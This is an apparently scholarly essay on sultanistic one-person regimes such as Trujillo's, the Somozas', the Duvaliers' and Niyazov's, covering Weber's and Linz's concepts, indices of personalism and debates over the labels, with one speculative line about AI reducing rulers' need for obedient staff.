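# Sultanistic Regimes: How Extreme One-Person Rule Worked, Why It Failed, and What AI Could Change

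## What a sultanistic regime is, and the four regimes examined here

A sultanistic regime is a government that one person runs at his own discretion and holds together by fear and rewards. It usually has ministries, courts, elections and a constitution, but no rule binds the ruler and no ideology guides him. Political scientists apply the term mainly to twentieth-century dictatorships, including Rafael Trujillo's Dominican Republic, the Duvalier family's Haiti and the Somoza family's Nicaragua. Several also apply it to Turkmenistan under Saparmurat Niyazov, a Communist Party official who became independent Turkmenistan's first president and ruled until he died in 2006. Few such regimes have existed. Scholars study them partly because they can last for decades and then fall apart quickly, and because democracy seldom follows.

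### Where the term comes from

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the word "sultanism" its technical meaning early in the twentieth century. He distinguished three reasons people accept authority as legitimate. They may accept it because it is customary (traditional authority), because the person giving orders holds an office under general rules (legal-rational authority), or because they believe a leader has extraordinary gifts (charismatic authority). Patrimonialism is a form of traditional authority in which a chief or king acquires officials and soldiers who serve him personally, much as servants serve the head of a household. He still has to respect custom in what he demands of people.

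Weber reserved the word sultanism for the extreme case, in which the master governs mainly at his own discretion. In a passage that H. E. Chehabi and Juan Linz (1998) quote in *A Theory of Sultanism 1*, he adds that such a ruler has more freedom to decide for himself, but never completely escapes tradition or replaces it with impersonal rules. Weber thought patrimonial rule and sultanism differed only in degree. A king who raises a customary tax has to deal with subjects who remember the old amount, while a sultanistic ruler's subjects may have no settled amount to appeal to.

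Weber regarded the Near East as the classical home of this kind of rule, and some scholars think the word "sultanistic" reflects a prejudice about Muslim countries. Chehabi and Linz reply that Weber also used it of China, and that a sultan, unlike a caliph, held a secular office. They concede that recent research on the Ottoman Empire tends to contradict Weber's picture, so the actual sultans may not have been sultanistic. David Nicholls, a historian of Haiti, raised a deeper objection at the 1990 conference that led to their book. He argued that Weber's sultan belonged to a traditional order, whereas the modern dictators ruled republics whose rule-bound institutions had decayed or had never fully formed. Chehabi and Linz accept the point and say that the strictly correct term is neosultanism, the extreme form of neopatrimonialism (rule through personal ties behind a front of modern offices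 and laws). They keep the shorter word because their colleagues already use it.

Linz, a Spanish political scientist, came to the idea through his work in the late 1950s on the regime of General Francisco Franco, which had governed all of Spain since the civil war ended in 1939. The prevailing model of dictatorship was totalitarianism, which scholars had drawn from Stalin and Hitler. Franco's regime did not fit that model, so Linz proposed another type, the authoritarian regime, in a 1964 article. Urruchúa's *Democracia, autoritarismo y totalitarismo* (2025) still treats that concept as fundamental to the debate about what Franco's regime was.

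By then Linz had reason to think that even the enlarged scheme was too small. In New York in the early 1950s he had met Jesús de Galíndez, a Basque exile who had lived in the Dominican Republic from 1939 to 1946, according to West Side Spirit's *The Jesus de Galindez Case* (2015), and had taught international law there. Galíndez represented the exiled Basque government and was an open enemy of Franco, yet Franco's diplomats in the city treated him courteously. The danger to him came from Trujillo, because he was writing a doctoral dissertation at Columbia University on the inner workings of Trujillo's rule. Sagás (1999), in *Bibliografía comentada sobre el caso Galíndez*, gives its title as "Trujillo's Dominican Republic: A Case Study of Latin American Dictatorship". In 1955 Galíndez told Linz that he feared for his life and had put the manuscript in a safe place.

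On 12 March 1956, shortly after defending the dissertation, Galíndez taught a graduate seminar at Columbia. At ten that evening he entered the subway at 57th Street and Eighth Avenue, and his friends never saw him again. He was a bachelor with irregular habits, so several days passed before anyone noticed he was missing. American investigators then found evidence that kidnappers had seized him and that Gerald Murphy, a 23-year-old American, had flown him to the Dominican Republic. Murphy also vanished, as TIME reported in *The Dictator's Long Arm*.

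Chehabi and Linz write that Galíndez died there under torture, but Block (1989), in *Violence, Corruption, and Clientelism*, writes that nobody knows whether he was alive or dead when he made the journey. Galíndez had led a complicated life, and had informed for the FBI during and after the Second World War, but Block has no doubt that he was killed because of the dissertation.

The case left Linz to explain how Trujillo's regime differed from Franco's. Franco's regime had executed opponents in large numbers, but opponents seem to have been better able to predict what it would do. Galíndez could form a fair idea of how Franco's consuls would treat him, while Trujillo was capable of sending kidnappers to Manhattan over a thesis. In his 1973 classification, Linz made Franco's Spain the model of authoritarian rule and Trujillo's Dominican Republic the model of a type he called "sultanistic",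 a neglected term he borrowed from Weber.

### The ideal type

Chehabi and Linz present the sultanistic regime as an ideal type, Weber's term for a deliberately pure model. No real case matches the model, but researchers can compare real cases with it.

The core of a sultanistic regime is the ruler's personal discretion. He overrides the rules of his own administration when they get in his way and feels no need to justify himself by any doctrine. Jean-Claude Duvalier, who took over Haiti from his father in 1971, reshuffled his cabinet about twice a year, often on his wife's advice, and his ministers worked in a climate of insecurity and paranoia. He once brought in well-regarded young technocrats to clean up the government and impress the United States. He soon dismissed several of them, some because his wife objected and others because they were serious about reform.

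People serve such a ruler for rewards and out of fear. They do so with little belief in him, though he may badly want them to believe. Trujillo called himself generalísimo and Benefactor of the Fatherland, and the capital, Santo Domingo, became Ciudad Trujillo. In Haiti, "Jean-Claudism" became the official state ideology in 1978. Chehabi and Linz think these rulers surround themselves with the trappings of charisma because they know they lack it. They call doctrines like this pseudo-ideologies, which appear after the ruler has taken power and which probably even he doesn't take seriously.

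A sultanistic ruler uses the same freedom to choose his staff himself. Very often they are relatives, friends, business associates or men who have done violence on his behalf. A professional army or civil service, by contrast, recruits by more or less general criteria and promotes people along known steps. Any standing the ruler's staff have in society comes from their submission to him, and he can take it away.

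Relatives do especially well. Trujillo's son Ramfis was a brigadier general at nine. Chehabi and Linz suggest that rulers of this kind may trust only their kin because the traditional elite looks down on them. Trujillo grew up poor and worked as head of security at a sugar mill, and the first Somoza once sold used cars in the United States. Several of these rulers married upward, as Somoza did into the powerful Debayle and Sacasa families. The dynastic habit helps distinguish this type from other kinds of one-man rule, because Stalin and Tito also concentrated power in themselves but did not raise their relatives to political prominence.

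A less visible feature of sultanistic rule is that it blurs the line between regime and state. Chehabi and Linz define a regime as the pattern in which people in a country allocate, use and abuse power. The state is the standing apparatus of bureaucracy, armed forces and courts. In an ordinary dictatorship an observer can tell the two apart, and much of the state survives when the dictator goes. A sultanistic ruler and his associates intervene in the state so often, and with so little regard for its professional standards, that in advanced cases regime and state become one. Public money and the ruler's own money become mixed in the same way. Even so, the post office works much as it would under any government, judges hear non-political cases, and village life may go on with little change. Chehabi and Linz judge how far the process has gone by how much these remaining areas of rule-bound administration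 come under attack.

On paper the country may remain a constitutional republic. Trujillo held elections throughout his rule and at various times left the presidency to four other men, one of them his brother. Haitians call this use of stand-in presidents *politique de doublure*, the politics of the understudy. The Somozas gained control of Nicaragua's Liberal Party in the 1930s. Before each election they split the opposition Conservatives by making deals with some of their leaders, then used fraud against the others. Keeping up the appearance of a republic also made it easier for anticommunists in the United States to support these governments.

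Sultanistic regimes have a narrow social base, although it may not start out that way. The Somozas at first had some backing among mestizos, people of mixed descent whom the old oligarchy had somewhat excluded. Such support tends to shrink as the ruler finds that he can do without allies, particularly if he controls income that does not depend on their consent. He is left with his family and his cronies. Each crony has clients, who have clients in turn, and Chehabi and Linz describe a multiplier effect that ties in enough people for the regime to function. Many people may therefore profit from the ruler, but they do not form a class or a movement, and each has his own reasons for being loyal.

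### How it differs from other dictatorships

In *Modern Nondemocratic Regimes*, Linz and Stepan (1996) argue for a separate category for sultanistic regimes by counting how many countries would otherwise be called "authoritarian". Of the 125 countries that had not been stable democracies from 1978 to 1987, nine had the worst possible score for political rights and civil liberties throughout, which they used as a rough stand-in for totalitarian rule. The other 116, or 93 per cent, would all be labelled "authoritarian", which explains little about how they differ. Linz and Stepan therefore compare types of regime on four points: how much pluralism the rulers allow, whether an ideology guides them, how far they mobilise the population, and how the leader exercises power.

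A sultanistic leader's position resembles a totalitarian leader's. Officials under both Stalin and Somoza served a man whose power had no defined limits and whose next move they could not predict. But Stalin also headed a party with a worked-out doctrine that his followers, and many foreign intellectuals, took seriously. The doctrine constrained him to some degree, since people could ask whether a policy was consistent with Marxism-Leninism, whereas no one had reason to judge Trujillo's policies against "Trujilloism". Totalitarian rulers also enrol the population in youth leagues, women's organisations and campaigns, while sultanistic rulers are mostly content with passivity and the occasional parade. Sultanistic rulers' control of society is therefore patchy. They may control the press almost as tightly as a totalitarian party would, because it threatens them, but leave other areas alone.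 Somoza, for example, let the Indians of Nicaragua's Atlantic coast run their own affairs.

Franco's Spain is the other comparison. Linz defines an authoritarian regime as having limited pluralism, a characteristic mentality rather than an elaborate ideology, little mobilisation, and a leader who exercises power "within formally ill-defined limits but actually quite predictable ones". Officers, judges and tax officials keep some professional norms, which limit what the leader can ask of them. Businesses and churches have a fairly secure sphere of their own. The regime may tolerate a semi-opposition, and may include moderates who could one day negotiate with moderates outside it. A sultanistic country can also have plenty of private business and social life, but the ruler can interfere in any of it at any moment, and nobody in his circle is independent enough to bargain with the opposition.

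Franco's last years show how the two types can approach each other. As he aged, relatives and courtiers pressed him to replace Prince Juan Carlos as his successor with the prince's cousin, who had married Franco's granddaughter. There were also suspicions of corruption around him. Chehabi and Linz call this kind of decay fin-de-règne sultanism, and they also find it in Leonid Brezhnev's last years in the Soviet Union. Franco resisted the pressure, and when he died the monarchy returned under the legal arrangements he had made. The Dominican Republic under Trujillo had no such arrangements to keep his family and the state separate.

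Chehabi and Linz insist that sultanistic and authoritarian regimes differ in more than degree, because their rulers conceive of politics differently. This is in tension with their statements that most sultanistic regimes develop out of some other form of rule, and that it might be more accurate to speak of sultanistic tendencies, which can be weak or strong and can change over time. Speaking of tendencies is easier to defend, and it suits the four regimes better because they had these tendencies to different degrees and at different times.

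### Four regimes

| Country and rulers | In power | How the first ruler got there | Manner of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominican Republic: Rafael Trujillo | 1930–1961 | As army commander, let a revolt topple the president, then won an election without real opponents | Assassination |
| Nicaragua: Anastasio Somoza García, then his sons Luis and Anastasio | 1936–1979 | As head of the National Guard, forced out the elected president | Revolution and flight |
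| Haiti: François Duvalier, then his son Jean-Claude | 1957–1986 | Won a presidential election | Mass protests and flight |
| Turkmenistan: Saparmurat Niyazov | 1985–2006 (independent from 1991) | Moscow made him head of the republic's Communist Party | Death in office; the system continued |

Trujillo and the first Somoza followed much the same path. The Dominican Republic and Nicaragua had both suffered from unstable governments and unpaid debts, and the United States had responded by taking over their customs houses and sending in Marines. The Marines stayed in the Dominican Republic from 1916 to 1924 and in Nicaragua, with a short break, from 1912 to 1933. Chehabi and Linz cite a 1922 textbook of international law whose chapter on "dependent states" lists Cuba, Panama, the Dominican Republic, Haiti and Nicaragua. All five later had a sultanistic ruler.

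On their account, the danger came when the foreigners withdrew. An occupying power that wants influence without the burden of occupation looks for a local man to guarantee its interests. It also leaves behind a partly modernised administration and, above all, a trained armed force. In a country where other institutions are weak, the commander of that force may have no serious rival. Trujillo joined the constabulary that the Marines were training and rose to command it before the end of the 1920s. When rebels marched on the capital in February 1930, he kept his troops in their barracks, and President Horacio Vásquez fell. Trujillo won the presidency in May, after intimidation had driven the other candidates out. Somoza García, who spoke good English and got on well with the Americans, received command of Nicaragua's new National Guard as the Marines left. In 1934 his men murdered Augusto Sandino,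 the guerrilla leader who had fought the occupation. Two years later he pushed out President Juan Bautista Sacasa, his wife's uncle, and in January 1937 he became president.

Both men began by strengthening the state after a period of decay. They built up the army and subdued regional challengers to the capital. Chehabi and Linz find that Reza Shah in Iran and Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire began the same way. A ruler who wants to control the whole country needs a state that can reach all of it. As each founder's power grew, his rule became more sultanistic, and he turned the institutions he had made effective into his personal property.

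Foreign interference only partly explains this. Egypt and China went through long crises of sovereignty without ending up under sultanistic rule. Chehabi and Linz argue that such a crisis favours sultanistic rule but is not enough to produce it. A suitable individual must also emerge, which they attribute partly to chance.

Haiti fits the path only loosely. The Marines occupied it from 1915 to 1934 and left behind a force called the Garde d'Haïti, but François Duvalier was not an officer and took office 23 years after the occupation ended. He was a doctor who won the 1957 election as the champion of *noirisme*, a doctrine that asserted the claims of the black majority against the lighter-skinned elite. For this reason, Chehabi and Linz do not count him as a pure case. He drew support from the black middle classes and maintained a patronage network that reached beyond his household. His son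 Jean-Claude, who succeeded him at nineteen, neglected the network, and as fewer people benefited from the regime, it moved close to the ideal type.

Linz and Stepan, however, list Haiti under both Duvaliers. Linz contributed to both texts, so this is hardly a disagreement between rival schools, and Linz and Stepan claim only that the countries on their list had strong sultanistic tendencies. Haiti under the elder Duvalier certainly did. Their most vivid example of a ruler's private instrument of terror is the Tonton Macoutes, the militia he created. He seems to have ruled by fear as arbitrarily as the definition of sultanism requires, but with more supporters than it allows.

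Niyazov departs furthest from the common path because Moscow put him in charge of an existing republic. Muhammetnazar Gapurov had run Soviet Turkmenistan since 1969 through a network of cronies, and by 1985 Moscow wanted to break up such networks across the republics. *Turkmenistan at the Last Stage of Perestroika* (Horák, 2016) explains why Moscow chose Niyazov. He belonged, at least formally, to the Akhal-Teke, the tribal group around the capital, Ashgabat, which had not held the top post since 1951. But he was an orphan whom the group did not regard as truly one of its own, so he would depend on Moscow. Once in office, he removed Gapurov's allies. Moscow kept direct control of the security services and the energy industry until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, which left Niyazov with no superior.

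One can stretch the theory to cover this case, since here too an outside power withdrew and left its local agent in control of the state apparatus. But the Marines left only a constabulary and a partly reformed administration, whereas Moscow left a complete state with its own ruling party and political police. Chehabi and Linz also describe a route that fits more closely, the decay of a totalitarian regime into personal rule, and their best example is Nicolae Ceaușescu's Romania. Denison (2006), in *Why do sultanistic regimes arise and persist?*, studied Niyazov's government in the field and concluded that their theory holds in its essentials but needs careful revision before it can cover postcommunist cases.

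In the late 1990s, Chehabi and Linz remarked only that Niyazov seemed to be on the way to becoming a dictator of this type. Annette Bohr, a specialist on Central Asia, called his regime sultanistic in a 2003 chapter, which Gürçam (2017) quotes in *An Analysis on the Authoritarian Nature of the Turkmenbashy Regime*. Bohr objected that scholars usually put Turkmenistan in the leftover category "authoritarian", and argued that Niyazov's despotism, his subversion of the constitution and his reliance on a foreign power matched Linz's description of sultanism more closely. Denison adopted the term in 2006. Kurian's *Turkménsky sultanizmus podľa Nijazova* also examines whether the term fits the regime, and Khar Center's *The Evolution Of Authoritarianism In Turkmenistan* calls Niyazov's model "neosultanist" and extends the description to his two successors.

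The way Niyazov governed from day to day is strong evidence for calling his regime sultanistic. He ruled by decree, bypassing a parliament whose members he had personally nominated. In 2003 he cut parliament's powers in favour of a People's Council of 2,504 members, which met once a year to congratulate him. He regularly reshuffled officials and took the title Turkmenbashy, head of the Turkmen. According to Gürçam, Niyazov also planned a book that would offer guidance on every question in life and serve as a kind of scripture.

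Other features of Niyazov's rule fit the theory less well. He founded no dynasty, and his cult of personality seems to have mattered more than the theory would predict. Chehabi and Linz regard a sultanistic ruler's ideology as mere show, whereas Denison counts the cult among the techniques that kept Niyazov in control.

*Turkmenistan* (Bohr 2016) describes striking continuity after Niyazov's death, when members of the elite agreed on a successor and kept the system as it was. Chehabi and Linz had declined to classify Alfredo Stroessner's Paraguay as sultanistic, and they felt confirmed when his Colorado Party won the first free elections after his fall, since that showed the party had an identity of its own. If the same test is applied to Turkmenistan, the institution that survived was the all-powerful presidency, with a new man in it. Niyazov's regime therefore looks sultanistic in how it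 worked, but as durable as a Soviet one.

However free of law and doctrine they were, all of these rulers needed many people to obey them, from the soldiers who guarded the palace to the clerks who collected customs duties. The subject has come up again because AI systems might one day do enough of that work to reduce a ruler's need for obedient people, though this is still speculative.

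## How personal rule is classified and measured

Scholars usually discuss rulers like Trujillo and Niyazov under one of two broader headings. Specialists on particular countries and regions often write about neopatrimonialism, because they study how patronage runs through a modern state. Researchers who use statistics to compare many countries write about personalist regimes, dictatorships in which one person controls policy and appointments. Both headings cover sultanistic regimes but also many milder governments, so a statistical finding about personalist regimes may not hold for the sultanistic ones.

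### Neopatrimonialism

Weber's patrimonial rulers were chiefs and kings. By the 1960s dozens of former colonies had become republics with constitutions and ministries, but many of them seemed to be governed through personal favours. In a 1968 article the sociologist Guenther Roth argued that Weber's concept fitted these new states if it no longer required traditional authority. A president could keep his followers with jobs and money, even if they did not believe that custom gave him a right to rule. Shmuel Eisenstadt, an Israeli sociologist, developed the idea in the early 1970s, and the modern form came to be called "neopatrimonialism" to distinguish it from Weber's.

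Political scientists still use the definition of a neopatrimonial regime from Bratton and Van de Walle's *Neopatrimonial Regimes and Political Transitions in Africa* (1994). In such a regime, the chief executive keeps his authority through personal patronage rather than ideology or law. Officials hand out public jobs, licences and contracts as personal favours. In return, the recipients mobilise support and refer decisions upwards as a mark of deference. Government offices look like those of any modern state, but people take them less to serve the public than to gain wealth and status.

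Bratton and Van de Walle used the concept of neopatrimonialism to explain Africa's political transitions between 1990 and 1993, when more than half of the continent's 52 governments held competitive elections. Existing theories of how dictatorships give way were based mostly on southern Europe and Latin America, where regimes had dealt with organised interests and moderates inside them could bargain with moderates outside. African presidents had mostly not built such arrangements. Bratton and Van de Walle argued that the way a regime has governed shapes the way it changes, so African transitions would centre on struggles over the ruler's personal discretion. They thought neopatrimonial practice was central to politics in only a few countries outside Africa, and named three, including Haiti.

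Chehabi and Linz treat sultanism as the extreme of this family of regimes. They would call a regime neopatrimonial rather than sultanistic if it has some sultanistic tendencies but its ruler has a wider circle of clients and less discretion. They give no cut-off for the size of the circle or the degree of discretion, so two historians could agree on every fact about the elder Duvalier's Haiti and still disagree about whether it was sultanistic.

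### The personalist category

Barbara Geddes, an American political scientist, proposed a simpler scheme in 1999. She sorted dictatorships by who holds power: a dominant party, the military as an institution, or a dictator whom neither a strong party nor a unified military can restrain. She called the last kind personalist. In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz extended the scheme to 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. The data contain 4,587 entries, one for each country in each year.

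Geddes, Wright and Frantz define a regime as a set of basic rules, often unwritten, about which group leaders can come from and who influences policy. The Somoza family's rule in Nicaragua therefore counts as one regime, although three men led it and the electoral rules changed. In *How Dictatorships Work*, they list the events that end a regime: the incumbents lose a competitive election and let the winner take office, the ruling group changes the rules so that leaders come from a different group, or force brings in a government with different rules. If one general on the ruling council replaces another, the regime continues. By the same reasoning, the men who agreed on Niyazov's successor in 2006 continued his regime.

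Each regime gets one label for its whole life, so the category doesn't show how personal rule develops. A newly installed commander and the same man thirty years later receive the same code. Milan Svolik, another political scientist, objected in 2012 that the types were not mutually exclusive, because each measured a different aspect of dictatorship. A ruler can govern through an army and a party while also filling both with his own men. This makes it hard to say objectively when such a regime turns from a party dictatorship into a personal one.

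### An index with eight questions

Geddes and her colleagues answered this problem with an index that can change every year. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, in *Personalism in Dictatorships*, describe its eight indicators, four about civilian politics and four about the armed forces. In each country and year, researchers ask whether:

- access to office depends on personal loyalty to the leader
- the leader created a new support party after taking power
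- he controls appointments to the party's executive committee
- that committee is absent or merely approves his decisions
- he personally controls the security apparatus
- he promotes loyal officers, or officers from his own group, or forces others to retire
- he has created a paramilitary force, presidential guard or new security force loyal to himself
- he imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial

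The index is not a simple count of the yes answers. It comes from an item response model, a method that examiners use to estimate a pupil's ability from right and wrong answers to questions of unequal difficulty. In its standard form, the probability of a yes on indicator *i* is

Pr(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)))

Here θ is the unobserved level of personalism in that country and year. The number bᵢ is the value of θ at which a yes is as likely as a no, and aᵢ measures how sharply the indicator separates more personal regimes from less personal ones. A computer estimates all three from the pattern of answers across the data set and rescales θ to run from 0 to 1. Two dictators with four yes answers each can therefore have different scores.

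Wright's *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* summarises dozens of recorded features of dictatorships along three dimensions, which match party dominance, military rule and personalism. These dimensions vary independently of the usual scales of democracy and autocracy, so a dictatorship can become more personal without becoming more closed.

Escribà-Folch and Timoneda used the eight indicators to trace the order in which dictators accumulate power. Scores rise quickly in a leader's first years and level off after about twenty. Of 466 dictators, 93 never made any of the eight moves. The average tenure among them, excluding two exceptions, was 2.7 years. The most common first step, in both civilian posts and the army, was to appoint loyal people. Seven dictators began on the military side with only a purge, and they lasted under four years on average, while the 29 who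 purged as a second step averaged sixteen. A ruler has to survive for some time before he can take a second step, so this difference is not evidence that waiting to purge keeps dictators in office.

The index also leaves out much of what Chehabi and Linz mean by sultanism. None of its eight questions concerns the ruler's relatives, his fortune, his lack of an ideology or the mixing of his money with the state's. Chehabi and Linz declined to call Alfredo Stroessner's regime in Paraguay sultanistic, but Escribà-Folch and Timoneda cite him as a dictator who was appointing people for loyalty by his third year and fully controlled his party by his thirteenth. Both judgements can be right, because a leader may dominate an organisation that could still outlast him.

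### Niyazov's scores, worked by hand

Turkmenistan shows what the questions can and cannot measure. The answers below compare 1990, when Niyazov still answered to Moscow, with 2006, the year he died. They are illustrative judgements from the historical record, not from the published data.

| Indicator | 1990 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Office depends on loyalty to him | Partly: he had removed his predecessor's allies, but Moscow could overrule him | Yes |
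| Created a new support party | No | No: he had renamed the Communist Party |
| Controls appointments to the party executive | Partly, under Moscow's supervision | Yes |
| Party executive absent or a rubber stamp | No: it answered to Moscow | Yes |
| Controls the security apparatus | No: Moscow did | Yes |
| Promotes loyal officers | No: the army was Soviet | Probably |
| Own guard or paramilitary force | No | Yes: a presidential guard |
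| Jails or kills officers without a fair trial | No | Yes in 2002, when he jailed his security chief; unclear for 2006 |

Niyazov goes from two doubtful answers to five firm ones and two probable or partial ones. The "no" on the party in 2006 is the least satisfactory result. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda point out that some dictators inherit a party and remake it instead of founding one, and Niyazov did that. Loyalty in office is also harder to establish than a "yes" suggests. *Nations in Transit 2007* (2007) reports that he dismissed all five regional governors in 2006 for falsifying wheat and cotton harvest figures, and removed his long-serving prosecutor general on corruption charges. Any government might dismiss officials for such reasons. The case for a "yes" rests on how regularly he purged the upper and middle ranks, and on the fact that no one could question his reasons.

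The published series could not show most of this change because Geddes and colleagues treat a country as a separate case only once it is independent. Their data on Niyazov therefore begin after Moscow had already left him in command of the police and the party.

Expert ratings of Turkmenistan were so close to the worst possible score that they could hardly record any further concentration of power. Freedom House's *Nations in Transit* (2006) gave the country the worst score, 7.00, for national democratic governance. An older governance rating had stood at 6.75 for several editions before it also reached 7.00. These ratings also measure how undemocratic a government is rather than how personal it is.

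### V-Dem's index, and how far the measures agree

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based in Gothenburg, collects judgements from thousands of country experts. Its neopatrimonialism index grew out of Sigman and Lindberg's *Neopatrimonialism and Democracy* (2017) and combines measures of clientelism, strong presidents and the use of state resources for political ends. The index covers democracies as well as dictatorships. V-Dem (2018) found that closed autocracies, which do not hold competitive elections, tended to score highest and liberal democracies lowest.

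The components are narrower than their names suggest. In Our World in Data's *Clientelism Index* (2025), clientelism means that politicians exchange goods, jobs or cash for electoral support. That fits a politician in a competitive election better than it fits Trujillo, who held elections without serious opponents and had little need to buy votes. For "presidentialism", experts judge whether the executive respects the constitution, whether courts and the electoral authority are independent, and whether the legislature can investigate the government, not whether the country has a president or a prime minister. A sultanistic ruler would do badly on all of these, but so might a disciplined ruling party that no individual controls.

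*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compares six measures of personal or unconstrained rule among autocracies, including V-Dem's presidentialism index and both measures by Geddes and colleagues. The correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, with most around 0.2, on a scale where 0 means two measures are unrelated and 1 means they move together perfectly. By comparison, eight measures of whether a country is an autocracy at all correlated at 0.73 or above. Even Geddes's category and the later index, which share authors, correlated at only 0.43, and they give conflicting results for Iran under both the Shah and the ayatollahs.

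Some of the disagreement between measures is reasonable, because they measure different things. *An index of personal power* distinguishes measures of constraints on the executive, measures of how much of a regime's lifespan one leader's rule takes up, and overall judgements of whether a regime is personal. But the choice of measure can determine a study's result. Blattman and colleagues tested whether personalist autocracies have slower economic growth. Using a measure by Jennifer Gandhi and Jane Lawrence Sumner, which stresses control of political office and freedom from party and military constraints, they found that a change from democracy to personalist autocracy was associated with a loss of nearly one per cent of GDP in the first year. They found no such loss when they used the eight-indicator index.

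The same problem affects any estimate of how common personalist rule is. Blattman and colleagues (2025, revised January 2026) say only that a few dozen autocracies are currently personalist, depending on the measure. They turned the eight-indicator index into a yes-or-no variable by splitting it at the median. This makes about half of the autocratic years in their sample personalist by construction, so the yes-or-no version can't be used to estimate what share of dictatorships are personalist.

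Escribà-Folch and Timoneda found that the average personalism score among dictatorships rose more or less steadily from 1950 to 2010. Blattman and colleagues add that Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping have since removed institutional checks on their own power in two of the most powerful autocracies. A higher average is only weak evidence of more sultanism, however, because personalist rule need not be sultanistic. Xi, for example, governs through a party with a doctrine, which Trujillo never had.

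### Objections to the concepts

Critics have complained for years that the term "neopatrimonialism" can describe almost any government, since personal favours and political scandals occur everywhere. By the 1980s some writers were calling neopatrimonialism the normal form of authority in the Third World. In 2007 Gero Erdmann and Ulf Engel argued that loose use had made the term a catch-all. They proposed keeping it for states where personal rule and legal rules coexist, so that people cannot be sure which will decide their case. In 2009 Anne Pitcher, Mary Moran and Michael Johnston argued that it was a mistake to use "patrimonialism" as a synonym for corruption, because Weber had meant a form of legitimate authority in which rulers and subjects had obligations to each other. They cited Botswana, whose leaders had built a democracy partly on such ties.

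Bratton and Van de Walle had anticipated the complaint. They accepted that neopatrimonial practice exists in all polities, but argued that personal relationships are marginal in bureaucratic states and the foundation of institutions in neopatrimonial ones. The distinction is sound, but applying it requires evidence about each country, and labelling most of a continent neopatrimonial at once tends to discourage people from looking for that evidence. V-Dem's index helps because it measures differences of degree between countries.

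It does not answer an objection that the economist Thandika Mkandawire raised in 2015. He argued that African governments labelled neopatrimonial had followed very different policies, and their economies had grown at very different rates, so the label could not explain economic performance. This is a serious problem for economists who blame slow growth on neopatrimonialism, but it matters less to an account of how a ruler keeps his followers, where patronage is what needs explaining.

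Sultanism faces nearly the opposite objection, that its cases are too few and too odd to form a type. Chehabi and Linz themselves list rival ways of classifying the same rulers. Robert Jackson and Carl Rosberg sorted Africa's personal rulers into princes, autocrats, prophets and tyrants, while Richard Sandbrook found sultanism almost everywhere on the continent. Another concern is circular reasoning, since Linz drew the concept from Trujillo's regime and we would expect it to fit that regime. Chehabi and Linz answer that other scholars then applied it to countries Linz had not had in mind, including Zaire, Venezuela and the Philippines.

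Raun (2012), in *Sultanism in the Modern World*, concluded that sultanistic regimes deserve a category of their own. He divides sultanism into traditional, new and post-totalitarian forms, and places Turkmenistan and North Korea in the last group. In all three, he argues, the state is more modern than the society around it, and the ruler uses it mainly for himself. Turkmenistan's Niyazov fits this scheme better than he fit the original theory. But the scheme also broadens the category, and North Korea lacks one of the type's defining traits because it has an elaborate official doctrine. Checking each trait separately is therefore safer than relying on the label.

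The word "sultanism" has been criticised as orientalist, and Jonathan Hartlyn, a political scientist, suggested replacing it with "discretionary neopatrimonialism". Chehabi and Linz defend the older word, arguing that a concept can be useful even if the case that inspired it was misdescribed. They also cite Halil İnalcık, a leading historian of the Ottoman Empire, who used Weber's concepts without contempt and traced the organisation of the caliphs' state to Byzantine and Persian models, not to Islam. This answers the suggestion that the term is anti-Islamic. But whatever its users intend, the word also keeps alive an older European picture of the East as the home of arbitrary power, and their defence is a weaker answer to that objection. Hartlyn's phrase is more accurate and describes the kind of rule more directly.

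Scholars may also be recognising sultanistic regimes by how they end, which would be a more damaging problem. The cases that Chehabi and Linz consider closest to the ideal type include the Somozas, Jean-Claude Duvalier, Fulgencio Batista in Cuba, Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines and Manuel Noriega in Panama. All of these regimes had fallen by the time their book appeared, and each ended with its ruler fleeing or in foreign custody. Chehabi and Linz also counted the survival of Stroessner's party as evidence that his regime did not belong with these. If scholars routinely classify regimes by what survives them, the claim that sultanistic regimes leave little behind will be partly true by definition.

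The bias is probably real, but it doesn't affect every case. Crawford Young and Thomas Turner applied Linz's idea to Mobutu's Zaire while Mobutu was still in power, and Chehabi and Linz saw sultanistic tendencies in North Korea, whose regime did not collapse. The best protection is to classify a regime by how it operates before anyone knows its fate. The yearly indicators do this better than a list of famous dictators. However, researchers still have to fill in many of them long afterwards, when a fallen regime's archives may be open and a surviving regime's are still closed.

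### The labels today, and the dispute over elected governments

In 2006, *Nations in Transit* called Turkmenistan one of the last two neo-Stalinist regimes in the world, along with North Korea. Ten years later, Bohr described the regime of Niyazov's successor as authoritarian, with a neopatrimonial system of government.

The harder disputes concern countries with real elections. Writers on Africa have long spoken of neopatrimonial democracy, and in 2025 a similar argument began over the United States. That February, Jonathan Rauch wrote in *The Atlantic* that Donald Trump governed in a patrimonial way, because he treated the state as his personal property and rewarded loyalty to himself. Rauch drew on the political scientists Stephen Hanson and Jeffrey Kopstein, who had applied the idea to several elected leaders the year before. They use patrimonialism to mean a style of running the state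 whose opposite is impersonal bureaucracy, not democracy, so a leader can win a fair election and still govern this way.

Trump's defenders reply that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president, and that officials who obey him are answerable to voters through him, whereas an independent bureaucracy answers to nobody. Some scholars who share Rauch's alarm prefer another term. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way warned in early 2025 of competitive authoritarianism, in which elections continue but the government uses the state against its opponents. They focus on whether the opposition can still win, while Rauch focuses on how officials get and keep their jobs.

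These questions can have different answers, which is a reason to measure them separately. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2021) do so in *Personalist ruling parties in democracies* by assessing how far a governing party serves its leader's career and how much more control the leader has over it than its other senior figures do. A country can score high on their measure without being a dictatorship. Blattman and colleagues similarly note that power was highly concentrated in Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Venezuela under Hugo Chávez, although neither was a fully closed autocracy.

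By Bratton and Van de Walle's standard, an elected government is neopatrimonial only if personal ties, and not law, generally decide who holds office and what officials do. Examples of favouritism are not enough to show this. Sultanism requires much more, since courts, legislatures and rival parties must also have lost the power to stop the ruler.

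## How rulers kept armed men obedient

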